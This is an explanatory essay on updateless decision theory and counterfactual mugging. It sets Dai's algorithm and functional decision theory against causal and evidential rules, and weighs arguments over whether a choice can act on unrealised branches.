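# Updateless decision theory and whether a choice can act on other branches of reality

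## Counterfactual mugging and the updateless rule

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent that follows it works out which complete plan of action would have looked best before it learned what it now knows, then carries out the part of that plan that fits its present situation. Wei Dai proposed the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong. In most situations, the plan recommends the same action that looks best given the agent's current knowledge. Philosophers and forum writers have argued mostly about one exception, counterfactual mugging.

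*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) had described that case on the same forum a few months earlier. A being called Omega, which is wholly honest and can work out what an agent would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has now landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

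Omega is a *predictor*. A *branch* is one way things could go from a chance event onward, and calling something a branch does not settle whether it exists. The coin toss has two branches, heads and tails. Once the agent has seen tails, heads is an *unrealised branch*, meaning that the agent's evidence rules out being in that branch.

Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The ranking reverses only because the agent has learned how the coin fell. It values money as much as before and has learned nothing new about the predictor.

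Nesov rules out the usual ways around the dilemma. The agent had no advance notice of the deal, so it could not promise to pay or otherwise commit itself. (With notice, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever turned the predictor down, and paying $100 would then be the smaller loss.) The agent will also never meet the predictor again, so it cannot build a reputation or earn the money back in a later round. And whatever the agent does, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result". In a postscript, Nesov also rules out an appeal to the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics by supposing that the coin falls the same way in nearly all of them.

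These stipulations matter more than they seem to. One commenter under Nesov's post offered an everyday version. A lottery firm comes to the door with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. The householder is out, so a friend called Bob buys one on the householder's behalf, picks the loser, and later asks for his $100 back. The householder seems to owe Bob the money. But another commenter answered that Bob will still be a friend next week. The householder's chance at the prize also never depended on being someone who would repay him. Without the friendship, the intuition that the householder should pay loses much of its support.

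The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported an earlier version of the case in 2007, before it had its current name. It was devised by Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin, but only to a traveller who would have given the penny if they had met a beggar instead. Von Korff started from the rule that people should plan all their future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, and then stick to them. A traveller who follows this rule gives the penny. Easwaran found this very odd behaviour, though he granted that it looks like the best overall plan to someone who does not yet know whom they will meet. Von Korff replied that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity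 would spread. This reply depends on many people having such meetings every day, whereas Nesov's case allows only one meeting.

### Why the standard rules refuse

Philosophers usually explain the two standard rules of choice through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent judges an act by what the act causes. Its choice can't change what is in the boxes, and taking both leaves it $1,000 better off whatever they hold, so it takes both. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent judges an act by how good a world it should expect, given that it does the act. It should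 expect $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the opaque box.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) compare these rules with a third standpoint, the *ex ante* one, which considers what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, before it faced the problem. In Newcomb's problem, it would have wanted to commit to taking one box, and the predictor need not be perfect for this to hold. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent will take one box and 0.25 if it will take both. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000, and two-boxing $251,000.

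So in Newcomb's problem the evidential rule and the *ex ante* standpoint agree, and it would be natural to expect an EDT agent to pay in the mugging as well. It refuses. Taking one box is good news only because the agent does not yet know what the box holds. After tails there is no news of that kind left to get. Given tails and payment, the agent expects to be $100 poorer, and given tails and refusal it expects no change. Its payment may be excellent evidence that the predictor would have paid out after heads. But the agent already knows that heads did not come up, so this evidence changes nothing in its estimate of how things will actually go. The CDT agent gets to the same refusal faster, since handing over $100 now causes the loss of $100 and nothing else. (Both verdicts take for granted that the agent is the one facing the real request, and not a copy of it inside the predictor's calculation.)

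An EDT agent that refuses to pay after tails would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent given the chance to commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make later. Familiar examples involve impatience. Someone who finds $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks may much prefer the $200 when both dates are a year away, and someone who sets an early alarm in the evening switches it off in the morning. The relative value of the rewards shifts as they get closer. In the mugging, however, the agent's preferences stay the same, and it changes its choice because it has correctly updated its beliefs on accurate information.

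The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states the principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable, roughly, if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, being sure to follow it. The principle can fail even for an agent that revises its beliefs in the standard way and knows that it will choose rationally at every step. An EDT agent could settle on paying before the toss, but could not rationally pay after tails.

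For a CDT agent, the date of the commitment matters too. Suppose the predictor works from a detailed scan of the agent. Before the scan, the CDT agent would bind itself to pay, because this would cause the scan to show a payer. After the scan it would decline, even if the coin had not yet landed, because the prediction would be based on a scan already taken. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about Newcomb's problem: if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent still prefers both boxes from any standpoint after birth. What a CDT agent would have committed to therefore depends on when it would have made the commitment, which is why Cooper and colleagues use an evidential notion of the *ex ante* best policy.

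The updateless rule can also favor refusing to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost both himself and his victim, an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, at least $150 million. Only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. The blackmailer predicts well and hates risk, so he releases the virus only when he is quite sure that the victim will pay. A CDT agent gets blackmailed because it will pay once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that plans to refuse does better, because the blackmailer never releases the virus against it.

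Soares and Fallenstein call choosing a whole plan *policy selection*, where a *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. They argue that an agent that selects policies will do at least as well as one that takes its observations as given and then picks the best action, because it can always imitate that agent, which cannot always imitate it. This is correct if one judges the agents by their expected results under the *prior*, the probabilities the agent had before its present observation. Much of the later dispute is about whether someone who has just seen tails should still judge by the prior.

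### Dai's algorithm

Policy selection had forerunners in philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein name David Gauthier, and later Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They also mention a procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, a year after Dai's post. Dai's contribution was to explain what it means for an agent that is itself a program to choose.

In Dai's set-up, the agent is a program S that takes an input X, a string encoding all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y, its decision. The physical world is also a program, or at least a mathematical object that one can treat as a program. At certain points this world-program calls S, meaning that it runs S on an input and uses the output. An agent that is unsure which world it lives in has a list of world-programs P1, P2 and so on, and preferences about how each of them runs.

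To decide, the agent considers each possible output in turn. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X gets Y back, and the agent traces what happens next in each. Some programs may instead contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S for the same input, and what happens in them also depends on Y. This is *logical dependence*, in which two events must match because both result from the same computation, though no signal passes between them (whether to call that influence is disputed). No real agent could work out all these consequences, so Dai equips it with a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the different ways the programs might run. Dai acknowledges that nobody knows how to build one. The agent uses those probabilities to choose the output with the highest expected utility.

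In the standard account, an agent that makes an observation sets the probability of the worlds that the observation excludes to zero, then renormalises, scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Dai's agent does neither, and uses its input X only to determine which calls to S the decision is about. If a world-program never calls S with X, and its course does not depend on the output in any other way, then it adds the same amount to the score of every option, so the agent can leave it out of the sum without renormalising the other probabilities.

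Despite its name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, earning a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The world-programs here are the possible orders of the balls. The agent's answer after a first red ball affects its score only in orders that begin with red. The next ball is red in four ninths of those orders, so 4/9 is the answer with the best average score. After two reds, the best answer is 3/8. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities by discarding the orders that don't match the draws so far. The updateless agent keeps those orders, but they don't change which answer is best, because that answer has no effect on the score in them.

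In the mugging, the unrealised branch does not drop out in this way. Dai wrote the example as a short program, given here with heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's coin. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". If the coin lands heads, the program calls the predictor, which works out what S would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". The agent's goal is to maximise the average of the two final balances.

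| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays. The expected advantage of paying over refusing is $4,950, the same as before the toss, even though the agent calculates it after seeing "tails". The calculation still includes the heads case because the payoff there depends on the agent's output for "tails".

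The table assumes a perfect predictor, but Dai only requires that returning "pay" make the prediction "pay" sufficiently more likely. If it raises the probability of that prediction by q, the agent's expected gain from heads is 0.5 × $10,000 × q and its expected loss from tails is 0.5 × $100. Paying therefore has the higher expected value whenever q is above 0.01, so a predictor barely better than guesswork is enough.

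In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Scott Garrabrant gave a general test for when an agent may safely assume what it seems to have observed. Under this test, an agent *observes* a fact only if its choice cannot affect whether the fact holds and would not affect anything it cares about if the fact did not hold. The agent with the urn meets both conditions. The agent in the mugging cannot affect the coin, but if the coin lands heads, its choice affects whether it receives $10,000, which it cares about. By this definition it has not observed the toss, even though it has seen the coin. This explains precisely why Dai's agent keeps the heads branch in its sum, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that money in an unrealised branch is not worth caring about.

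### From one output to a whole policy

Dai's first version picks the best output for the input it has received. In early 2010 Dai found a case in which this goes wrong. The predictor copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose alike, neither gets anything. Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the other letter, both options are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one letter and may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

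The repair is to choose the whole table of responses at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions formally, and calls the repaired one UDT1.1, as Dai did. Let f be a policy, a function from every possible input to an output. Let E be one complete way in which all the world-programs might run, and U(E) its utility. Let M(f, E) be the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that things would run as E if the agent followed f. The agent computes

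EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over every E,

and finds the policy f\* for which this is highest. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f\*(X). The two copies now compare four policies. "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2" both earn $10 apiece. Since the copies run the same program they break the tie in the same way, arrive at the same policy, and so choose different letters.

The change makes no difference in the mugging, because only the response to "tails" matters there. With a perfect predictor, M gives probability 1 to a single E for each policy. If f is to pay, the balances are $0 and $10,100, and U(E) is 5,050. If f is to refuse, they are $100 and $100, and U(E) is 100. The coin's one-half is part of U, as the weight the agent gives to each run, because M covers only the agent's uncertainty about how programs run. The arithmetic is the same whether one describes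 the agent as having a belief about the coin that it declines to revise or as caring equally about two runs of a program.

Choosing by policy also works better in some cases without Omega. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks but cannot see her face, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer from her silence that the card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy loses her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. An Alice who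 keeps quiet with a low card therefore gives up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high one. Most card players would call that good play, which may be the best evidence that the updateless answer is less strange than it seems in cases with Omega.

However, how well the rule works depends on the prior it starts from. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent has probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about one third. In Nesov's case the agent has no reason to expect a No-mega, so paying is still the better policy. But the agent must have some view of which beings and bargains it might have met, and Demski and Garrabrant concede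 that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

If we accept the prior, an agent that follows the updateless rule pays the $100. Its payment could be interpreted in four ways. The agent may pay because its choice determines what happens in the heads branch. Its choice may instead affect only its own branch, and it may be acting as it would have bound itself to act if it had been given the chance. It may be hedging, because it might be the copy that the predictor runs to find out what the agent would do. Or it may be making a $100 mistake.

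## The view that a choice acts on other branches

On the *branch-influence reading*, an updateless agent's choice determines what happens in other branches, and the agent makes its choice for that reason. It pays $100 after tails to make the predictor pay it after heads. The bluntest version, in the *Counterfactual Mugging* entry of LessWrong's old wiki, is that an updateless agent pays because its decision "can influence both the 'heads branch' and 'tails branch' of the universe". The entry also repeats Nesov's condition that nothing else in reality will happen differently, whatever the agent does. The two statements are consistent only if "reality" means the branch the agent is in and "the universe" means something larger. One forum commenter similarly wrote that paying changes nothing in reality, but that the agent still decides what reality looks like across all possible worlds.

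Other writers varied in how cautiously they described the effect of a choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote that an agent's choice of output "must also affect" programs that never run the agent's own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, summed up a related theory of his own in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That output includes the output of every other copy and simulation of the computation. His phrase "as though" leaves open whether the control is real.

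### One computation in two branches

In the mugging as Dai programmed it, the agent and the predictor solve the same problem. In the tails branch, the agent works out what to do on hearing "tails", and in the heads branch, the predictor works out what the agent would do on hearing "tails". If the predictor is perfect, their answers must match.

So the link runs through the prediction, not directly from the agent who saw tails to the agent who saw heads. The agent who saw heads makes no decision and just receives $10,000 or nothing. Once the predictor has its answer, the rest of the heads branch follows by ordinary cause and effect. If the predictor does its calculation before the toss, the prediction belongs to the past that both branches share, and only the payout is confined to heads.

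The agent can't avoid this by reasoning further. The predictor's calculation starts from the input "tails", so it includes any reasoning the agent would do after seeing tails. If that reasoning is "heads is no longer possible, so I'll keep my money", the predictor calculates that the agent won't pay, and the agent gets nothing in the heads branch.

Dai calls everything an output settles in this way, even in programs that run different code, its *logical consequences*. The other code need not be fully equivalent to the agent's. It might return only the first bit of the agent's output, or agree with the agent on only some inputs. A predictor in the mugging, for example, has to match the agent only on the input "tails".

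*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may have quite different designs, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads the answer off one can be fairly sure of the other's answer, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. Similarly, the predictor may use a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation, and an occasional error weakens the link without breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on the function that both compute. In functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of Dai's theory, the agent imagines that its decision function gives a different output, and that everything that subjunctively depends on that output changes to match.

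This is narrower than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, picking a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and gives nearly all of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, but an FDT agent who likes smoking will smoke, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on a prediction of her decision.

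They add a test that even a CDT agent can apply. She would gladly commit, before Newcomb's predictor examines her, to taking one box, but would see no point in committing not to smoke. The branch-influence reading therefore doesn't let agents influence everything that correlates with their choices.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a vivid argument that such dependence amounts to control, though he aimed it at CDT in general, not at the mugging. In his example, a deterministic AI system, which always gives the same output for the same input, wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and shows both exactly the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself.

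A CDT agent takes the $1,000. No signal from it could reach the copy in time, and whatever the copy does, taking the money leaves the agent $1,000 better off. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the copy will also take the $1,000. It then values sending the million at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking the thousand at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that the agent should instead expect $1,000,000 if it sends the million and $1,000 if it takes the thousand, because the copy will make the same choice. The CDT agent bases its choice partly on two outcomes that cannot happen, in which one sends and the other takes.

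The whiteboard example illustrates the same point without money. An agent can make words appear on its copy's whiteboard by writing them on its own. It could not make the two boards differ even for a prize of ten million dollars, because the copy will try every trick the agent tries. Carlsmith calls this "acausal control" and finds it extremely strange, but he thinks the case shows that it exists. He adds that the argument works equally well before and after the copying, so it does not depend on a promise the agent has made to itself.

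Carlsmith thinks the agent should still send the million if the copies are imperfect, say because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, so long as their choices remain closely correlated. He admits that the feeling of control fades as the copies grow less alike. Two slightly different minds would soon write different things, though they might still press the same button when real money was at stake.

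The control also can't transmit information. A forum commenter imagined a perfect simulation of someone's mind on a spaceship. As long as neither the person nor the simulation hears anything from outside, each can settle what the other does, but neither can use something only it has learned to steer the other. Likewise, an agent in the tails branch can't tell its counterpart in heads how the coin fell, and can settle only the answer to one question there.

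### Control without change

Carlsmith distinguishes changing a fact from determining what it always was. He uses this distinction to explain why it isn't absurd to say that an agent controls something already fixed, such as a prediction made last week. Suppose the program was copied on Monday and makes its choice on Friday. On Monday it was already a fact which button the program would press given Friday's inputs, even if nobody had worked it out. The agent can't change that fact on Friday, but its choice determines what the fact has been all along. If it presses "send", an untouched copy from Monday will also press "send" when later run on the same inputs.

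To justify calling this control, Carlsmith relies on *compatibilism*, the view that people can choose freely even if the past and the laws of nature determine what they will do. Opponents of compatibilism have a classic argument that an agent free to do either of two things in a deterministic world would also have to be free to choose the past or the laws. Nobody can choose those, so nobody in such a world is free. Carlsmith accepts that the first freedom requires the second, but concludes that because agents are free, they choose the past in some sense. In a deterministic world, people can't change the future any more than they can change the past. They can only settle what the future was always going to be, and they readily call that control.

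This answers the complaint that it is too late to control a fixed fact well, but it does not show that settling a distant fact is the same relation as causing one. A causal decision theorist can also be a compatibilist and say that people control the future because their acts cause it. Ordinary control also runs in one direction, as when a driver steers a car. But the twins are symmetrical, and Carlsmith concedes that each is equally the other's puppet.

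Some writers who accept the dependence have therefore used milder terms for it. In 1991, the philosopher John Leslie described a man who has a perfect clone and ensures that two birds die by throwing a stone at one. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation". A commenter under Dai's post preferred to say that agents have a choice about the output of a computation, because "control" sounds too much like "cause", but thought the difference was not substantive.

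Nate Soares, in notes he sent to Carlsmith about the twins, traced the problem to the word "you". If an agent's whole mind runs in two places, no further fact makes one of them the real agent. The agent acts in both places, so it isn't mysterious that the two bodies move alike. Most predictors, however, do not reproduce a whole mind. Soares imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who couldn't predict what anyone would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether they would take one box. Omicron needs to reproduce only the part of a person that makes simple choices. Soares therefore denies that he personally can control the past. He attributes the control to his decision procedure, which controls only what comes afterwards in each place where it runs.

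Carlsmith asked whether Soares controls the output of his own procedure. Soares replied that the procedure controls him. Carlsmith suspected they would soon be arguing about the best way to talk, and said he wasn't strongly attached to either way of talking.

Soares's version has a clear advantage in the mugging because it doesn't require any influence to pass from the tails branch to the heads branch. The procedure runs once in each branch, and in heads its output leads to the payout through the predictor, by ordinary causation. The remaining difficulty is that the person deciding whether to pay $100 is only in the tails branch, and needs a reason to choose for the sake of the heads branch.

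### Supposing the impossible

Critics can accept all of this dependence and still deny that an agent can make use of it. To compare paying with refusing, an FDT agent must suppose that its decision function gives each answer. But a fixed function has only one output for a given input, so at least one of these suppositions is mathematically false, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

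Schwarz (2018) argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has a good model for supposing impossible propositions. He had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published much of his report. Mathematicians suppose impossible propositions when they prove something by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if an FDT agent's function recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would also stop making sense, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out.

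Schwarz also asks whether the function would still give the same answers to other problems if it had given a different answer to this one. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Schwarz also objects to the ordinary-language version. Someone who sees that a box is empty would naturally say that if they took it, they would get an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if the right answer were that they would find a million dollars. Schwarz allows that when a predictor is very reliable, "if" can have a "backtracking" sense, in which we reason from the choice back to the prediction. More usually, we hold the past fixed. An agent who does this in the mugging will say that refusing would not change the predictor's arrangements for heads.

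Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They add that the scenarios an agent imagines are just tools for comparing acts and need not describe worlds that exist in any sense. The mathematical example shows that people can reason this way, but it doesn't give the rules for doing so, which Schwarz was asking for.

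Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, came closer to supplying them. He starts from a puzzle about Dai's picture. The world-program takes no inputs from outside, so its code alone fixes its result, and there seems to be nothing left for an agent inside it to control. His answer is that an agent generally can't work out its own decision before making it, but can make a statement about that decision true by deciding. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reasons by formal proof can establish this pair of statements:

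- If the agent takes one box, the world-program returns 1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, the world-program returns 1,000.

These are plain logical conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false. One of them is true only for that reason, but the agent does not know which because it has not yet decided. It uses both conditionals to decide and takes one box, so the conditional about taking one box is the one whose "if" part is true.

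This answers the round square objection. To run into Schwarz's explosion, the agent would have to prove two incompatible results of the same act, such as that taking both boxes returns 1,000 and that it returns 2,000. It could then prove that it won't take both boxes, which it normally can't do before it decides. In the discussion that followed, Nesov mentioned the safeguard of having the agent perform any act as soon as it proves that it won't. Then no such proof can exist unless the agent's reasoning is itself inconsistent. The options the agent won't take look to it like consistent worlds, although strictly they are impossible.

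The method works for agents that prove theorems about small, fully specified worlds. It gives no probabilities to agents that are unsure about mathematics, so Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities still applies to them. Jessica Taylor describes another problem in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). If an agent becomes sure in advance of what it will do, it can prove that any other act would lead to disaster, because a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. It then does what it was sure it would do, however bad that is.

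One way to avoid impossible suppositions is to replace them with possible ones. Schwarz wondered why an FDT agent could not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, a proposition that might be true or false. Taylor developed a similar idea for a robot that reads its own source code, does X, and later asks what would have happened if it had done Y. On Taylor's proposal, the robot would have had different source code and would have read that different code beforehand, which involves no contradiction.

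But the robot now has to consider what sort of world would have given it different code. One commenter pointed out that a robot with a lifetime's experience of going left might go right only in a very unusual world. If rewards were high in that world, the robot might turn right to resemble its counterpart there, which is a bad reason to turn right in its actual world. Taylor accepted that the proposal would have much in common with EDT. This weakens the branch-influence reading, because an agent that reasons this way seems to be learning what kind of agent it is, and to be acting on other branches only in a weak sense.

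The missing theory matters less in the mugging than for FDT in general, because the agent has to evaluate only one impossible supposition and the story specifies the result. If the function returns "pay" on "tails", the predictor pays after heads, and if it returns "refuse", the predictor does not. Someone who rejects the word "influence" can still use both facts in deciding.

### From the twins to the mugging

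Even if the twins show that an agent can control what it does not cause, the heads branch clearly differs from the distant room. Both twins exist, and the copy's million dollars arrives in the agent's own account. But an agent who pays after tails will never be anywhere the $10,000 arrives.

The branch-influence reading must therefore assume both that the agent's choice determines what happens in the heads branch and that the agent, having seen tails, has reason to care what happens there. The twin case supports only the first assumption. In the whiteboard case, an agent can decide what appears on a board light-years away, but this gives it no reason to write one thing rather than another unless it wants something to appear there. In the version with money, the agent has a reason because it wants to be rich.

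A little algebra keeps the premises apart. Let q again be the amount by which returning "pay" makes a prediction of payment more likely. Let h and t be the weights that the agent gives to the heads and tails branches when it decides, after seeing the coin. Paying is then better than refusing if

h × q × $10,000 > t × $100.

The claim about determination is that q is above zero, and the claim about caring is that h is above zero. Because h and q are multiplied together, a large value of one can't make up for a zero in the other. Dai's agent keeps both weights at ½, as they were before the toss. A CDT agent that treats the prediction as fixed sets q to zero. An EDT agent may set q as high as 1 and still refuse, because it sets h to zero once it has seen tails.

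Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is an even clearer example. An agent that follows it chooses as though it controlled every copy of its computation. But it also updates on what it has seen, so it has no reason to pay after tails. As Taylor notes, this updating makes the agent dynamically inconsistent in the mugging.

Nesov's pairs of conditionals lead to the same result. If the world-program contains both outcomes of the toss, as Dai's does, the agent can prove that paying yields an average balance of $5,050 and refusing yields $100. If the program contains only the tails outcome, the agent can prove that paying yields $0 and refusing yields $100. The predictor's answer depends on the agent equally in both cases. The agent pays in the first case and refuses in the second because the program it cares about, as set by its programmers or its own values, contains different outcomes.

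Two kinds of unreal world are easy to confuse here. Given the agent's program, the world in which it acts differently is impossible, though Nesov explains how the agent can still reason about it. The world in which the coin landed heads is possible but did not happen. A good account of impossible suppositions would let the agent work out what its refusal implies about the heads world, but would not settle whether that matters.

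Another of Carlsmith's arguments has the same gap. In support of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, he imagines first playing it many times with toy money. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 every time the player takes only that box, and is empty every time the player takes both. When the player moves on to real money, they feel able to decide what the opaque box contains. Practice rounds of the mugging would be just as instructive, since players would find that they get $10,000 after heads if and only if they are the sort who pay after tails. But they would learn this from rounds in which the coin landed heads, whereas Nesov's case has only one round, and the coin has landed tails.

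Carlsmith separately discusses cases in which an agent follows a policy at a known and certain loss, and he doesn't claim that the twins example settles them. He is willing to accept some such losses. He also suggests that talk of controlling the past may be "just talk" in these cases, since someone could follow the same policies without believing in any strange form of control.

The agent would have a reason to care about heads if that branch existed somewhere, or if the agent valued outcomes there whether or not they exist. With a perfect predictor (q = 1), the agent only has to give heads more than a hundredth of the weight it gives tails for paying to be better. An agent that gives heads no weight will keep the $100, even if it agrees that its refusal determines what the predictor would have done.

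## The view that unrealised branches do not matter

On the *refusal view*, an agent that has learned the coin fell tails, and is not bound to pay, should keep its $100. A refuser can accept everything about logical dependence. The forum writer Chris Leong, who eventually came round to paying, set out the refuser's position. The refuser grants that an agent who won't pay after tails would have missed out on $10,000 after heads, but denies that this is relevant now, since the coin did not land heads and the agent has therefore lost nothing. Leong warned that repeating how much the agent would have missed does not answer the refuser, who has already agreed to that.

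Several popular arguments for paying mostly restate the claim that the agent should pay. One is that payers do better on average. Leong called this circular. The average includes the heads branch, so the argument can persuade only someone who already has a reason to count what happens there. Another argument uses Yudkowsky's slogan, from his defence of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, that rational agents should win and should not cling to any particular ritual of thought. But after tails, the agent who refuses ends up with more money. An agent that doesn't cling to any way of reasoning can also abandon updateless reasoning and keep its $100.

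Leong also noticed that acting as if committed leaves an agent richer in Newcomb's problem but poorer after tails in the counterfactual mugging. In both problems, the act settles whether the agent was in effect committed all along. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem turns out to have been committed and finds the million there, while one that refuses to pay after tails turns out never to have been committed and still has its $100.

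A more practical argument is that someone who gives even a one-in-fifty chance to the refusal view being wrong should perhaps pay, given the sums. That figure is about right if paying is worth $4,950 on the updateless view and −$100 on the refusal view, since the expected gain and loss then balance when the updateless view has a probability of just under 0.02. Leong thought this might be good advice for a person who really met the predictor, but it doesn't help anyone find out which view is correct.

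Paying may also seem reasonable partly because the price is low. Leong asked what an agent should do if the predictor wanted its hand, and would have saved its life in the other branch. That is arguably as good a bargain as the original, but keeping the hand is much more tempting. One defender of paying answered that if two people would each run a grave risk to save the other, the one who loses a hand has still made a good deal, but in that case the other person exists and is saved.

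The same defender objected that the refuser also begs the question, by assuming that the agent should judge from its position after the toss. Leong admitted having no argument from first principles for considering only one branch, and treated doing so as an ordinary person's starting point. Other writers have tried to defend that starting point with stronger arguments.

### Holding the known facts fixed

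Leong put the refuser's reasoning into a general rule, *Principle F*. If an agent knows some fact F before it decides, F must be true in every scenario it imagines when it compares its options. An agent that knows the coin fell tails must therefore compare paying in a tails world with refusing in a tails world, and the only difference between the two is $100. Dai's agent breaks the rule when it averages the balances after heads and tails, because the heads scenario contradicts what it knows.

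As it stands, Principle F is too strong. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that he will pay on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows that the driver picked him up. Principle F requires him to hold that fact fixed, so paying looks like pure loss. But the driver picked him up because of a prediction about this decision. If the driver's predictions are never wrong, the hitchhiker cannot reach the city and then not pay. A commenter therefore objected that Principle F fails to distinguish facts that depend on the agent's decision from facts that do not.

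The obvious repair is to hold fixed only the known facts that don't depend on the decision. The hitchhiker can then pay. But the agent in the mugging still refuses, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on its decision, either causally or logically, and the coin can land tails even if the agent keeps its money. The commenter likewise thought it consistent to pay whenever a prediction of payment brings the agent money in the real world, and to refuse in the mugging, where it doesn't.

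So the refuser can accept a good deal of functional decision theory and still keep the $100. The repaired rule resembles the first half of Garrabrant's test for observation, that the agent's choice cannot affect the fact. A refuser has no use for the second half, since it matters only to someone who cares about money in the heads branch. (Leong gave up Principle F because of a variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which the predictor asks for money however the coin lands.)

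### Guaranteed payoffs

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) defends a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. It says that a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of coping with uncertainty, and she has none. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle. In the mugging, an agent that has seen tails is certain of both payoffs, so under Guaranteed Payoffs it should refuse to pay.

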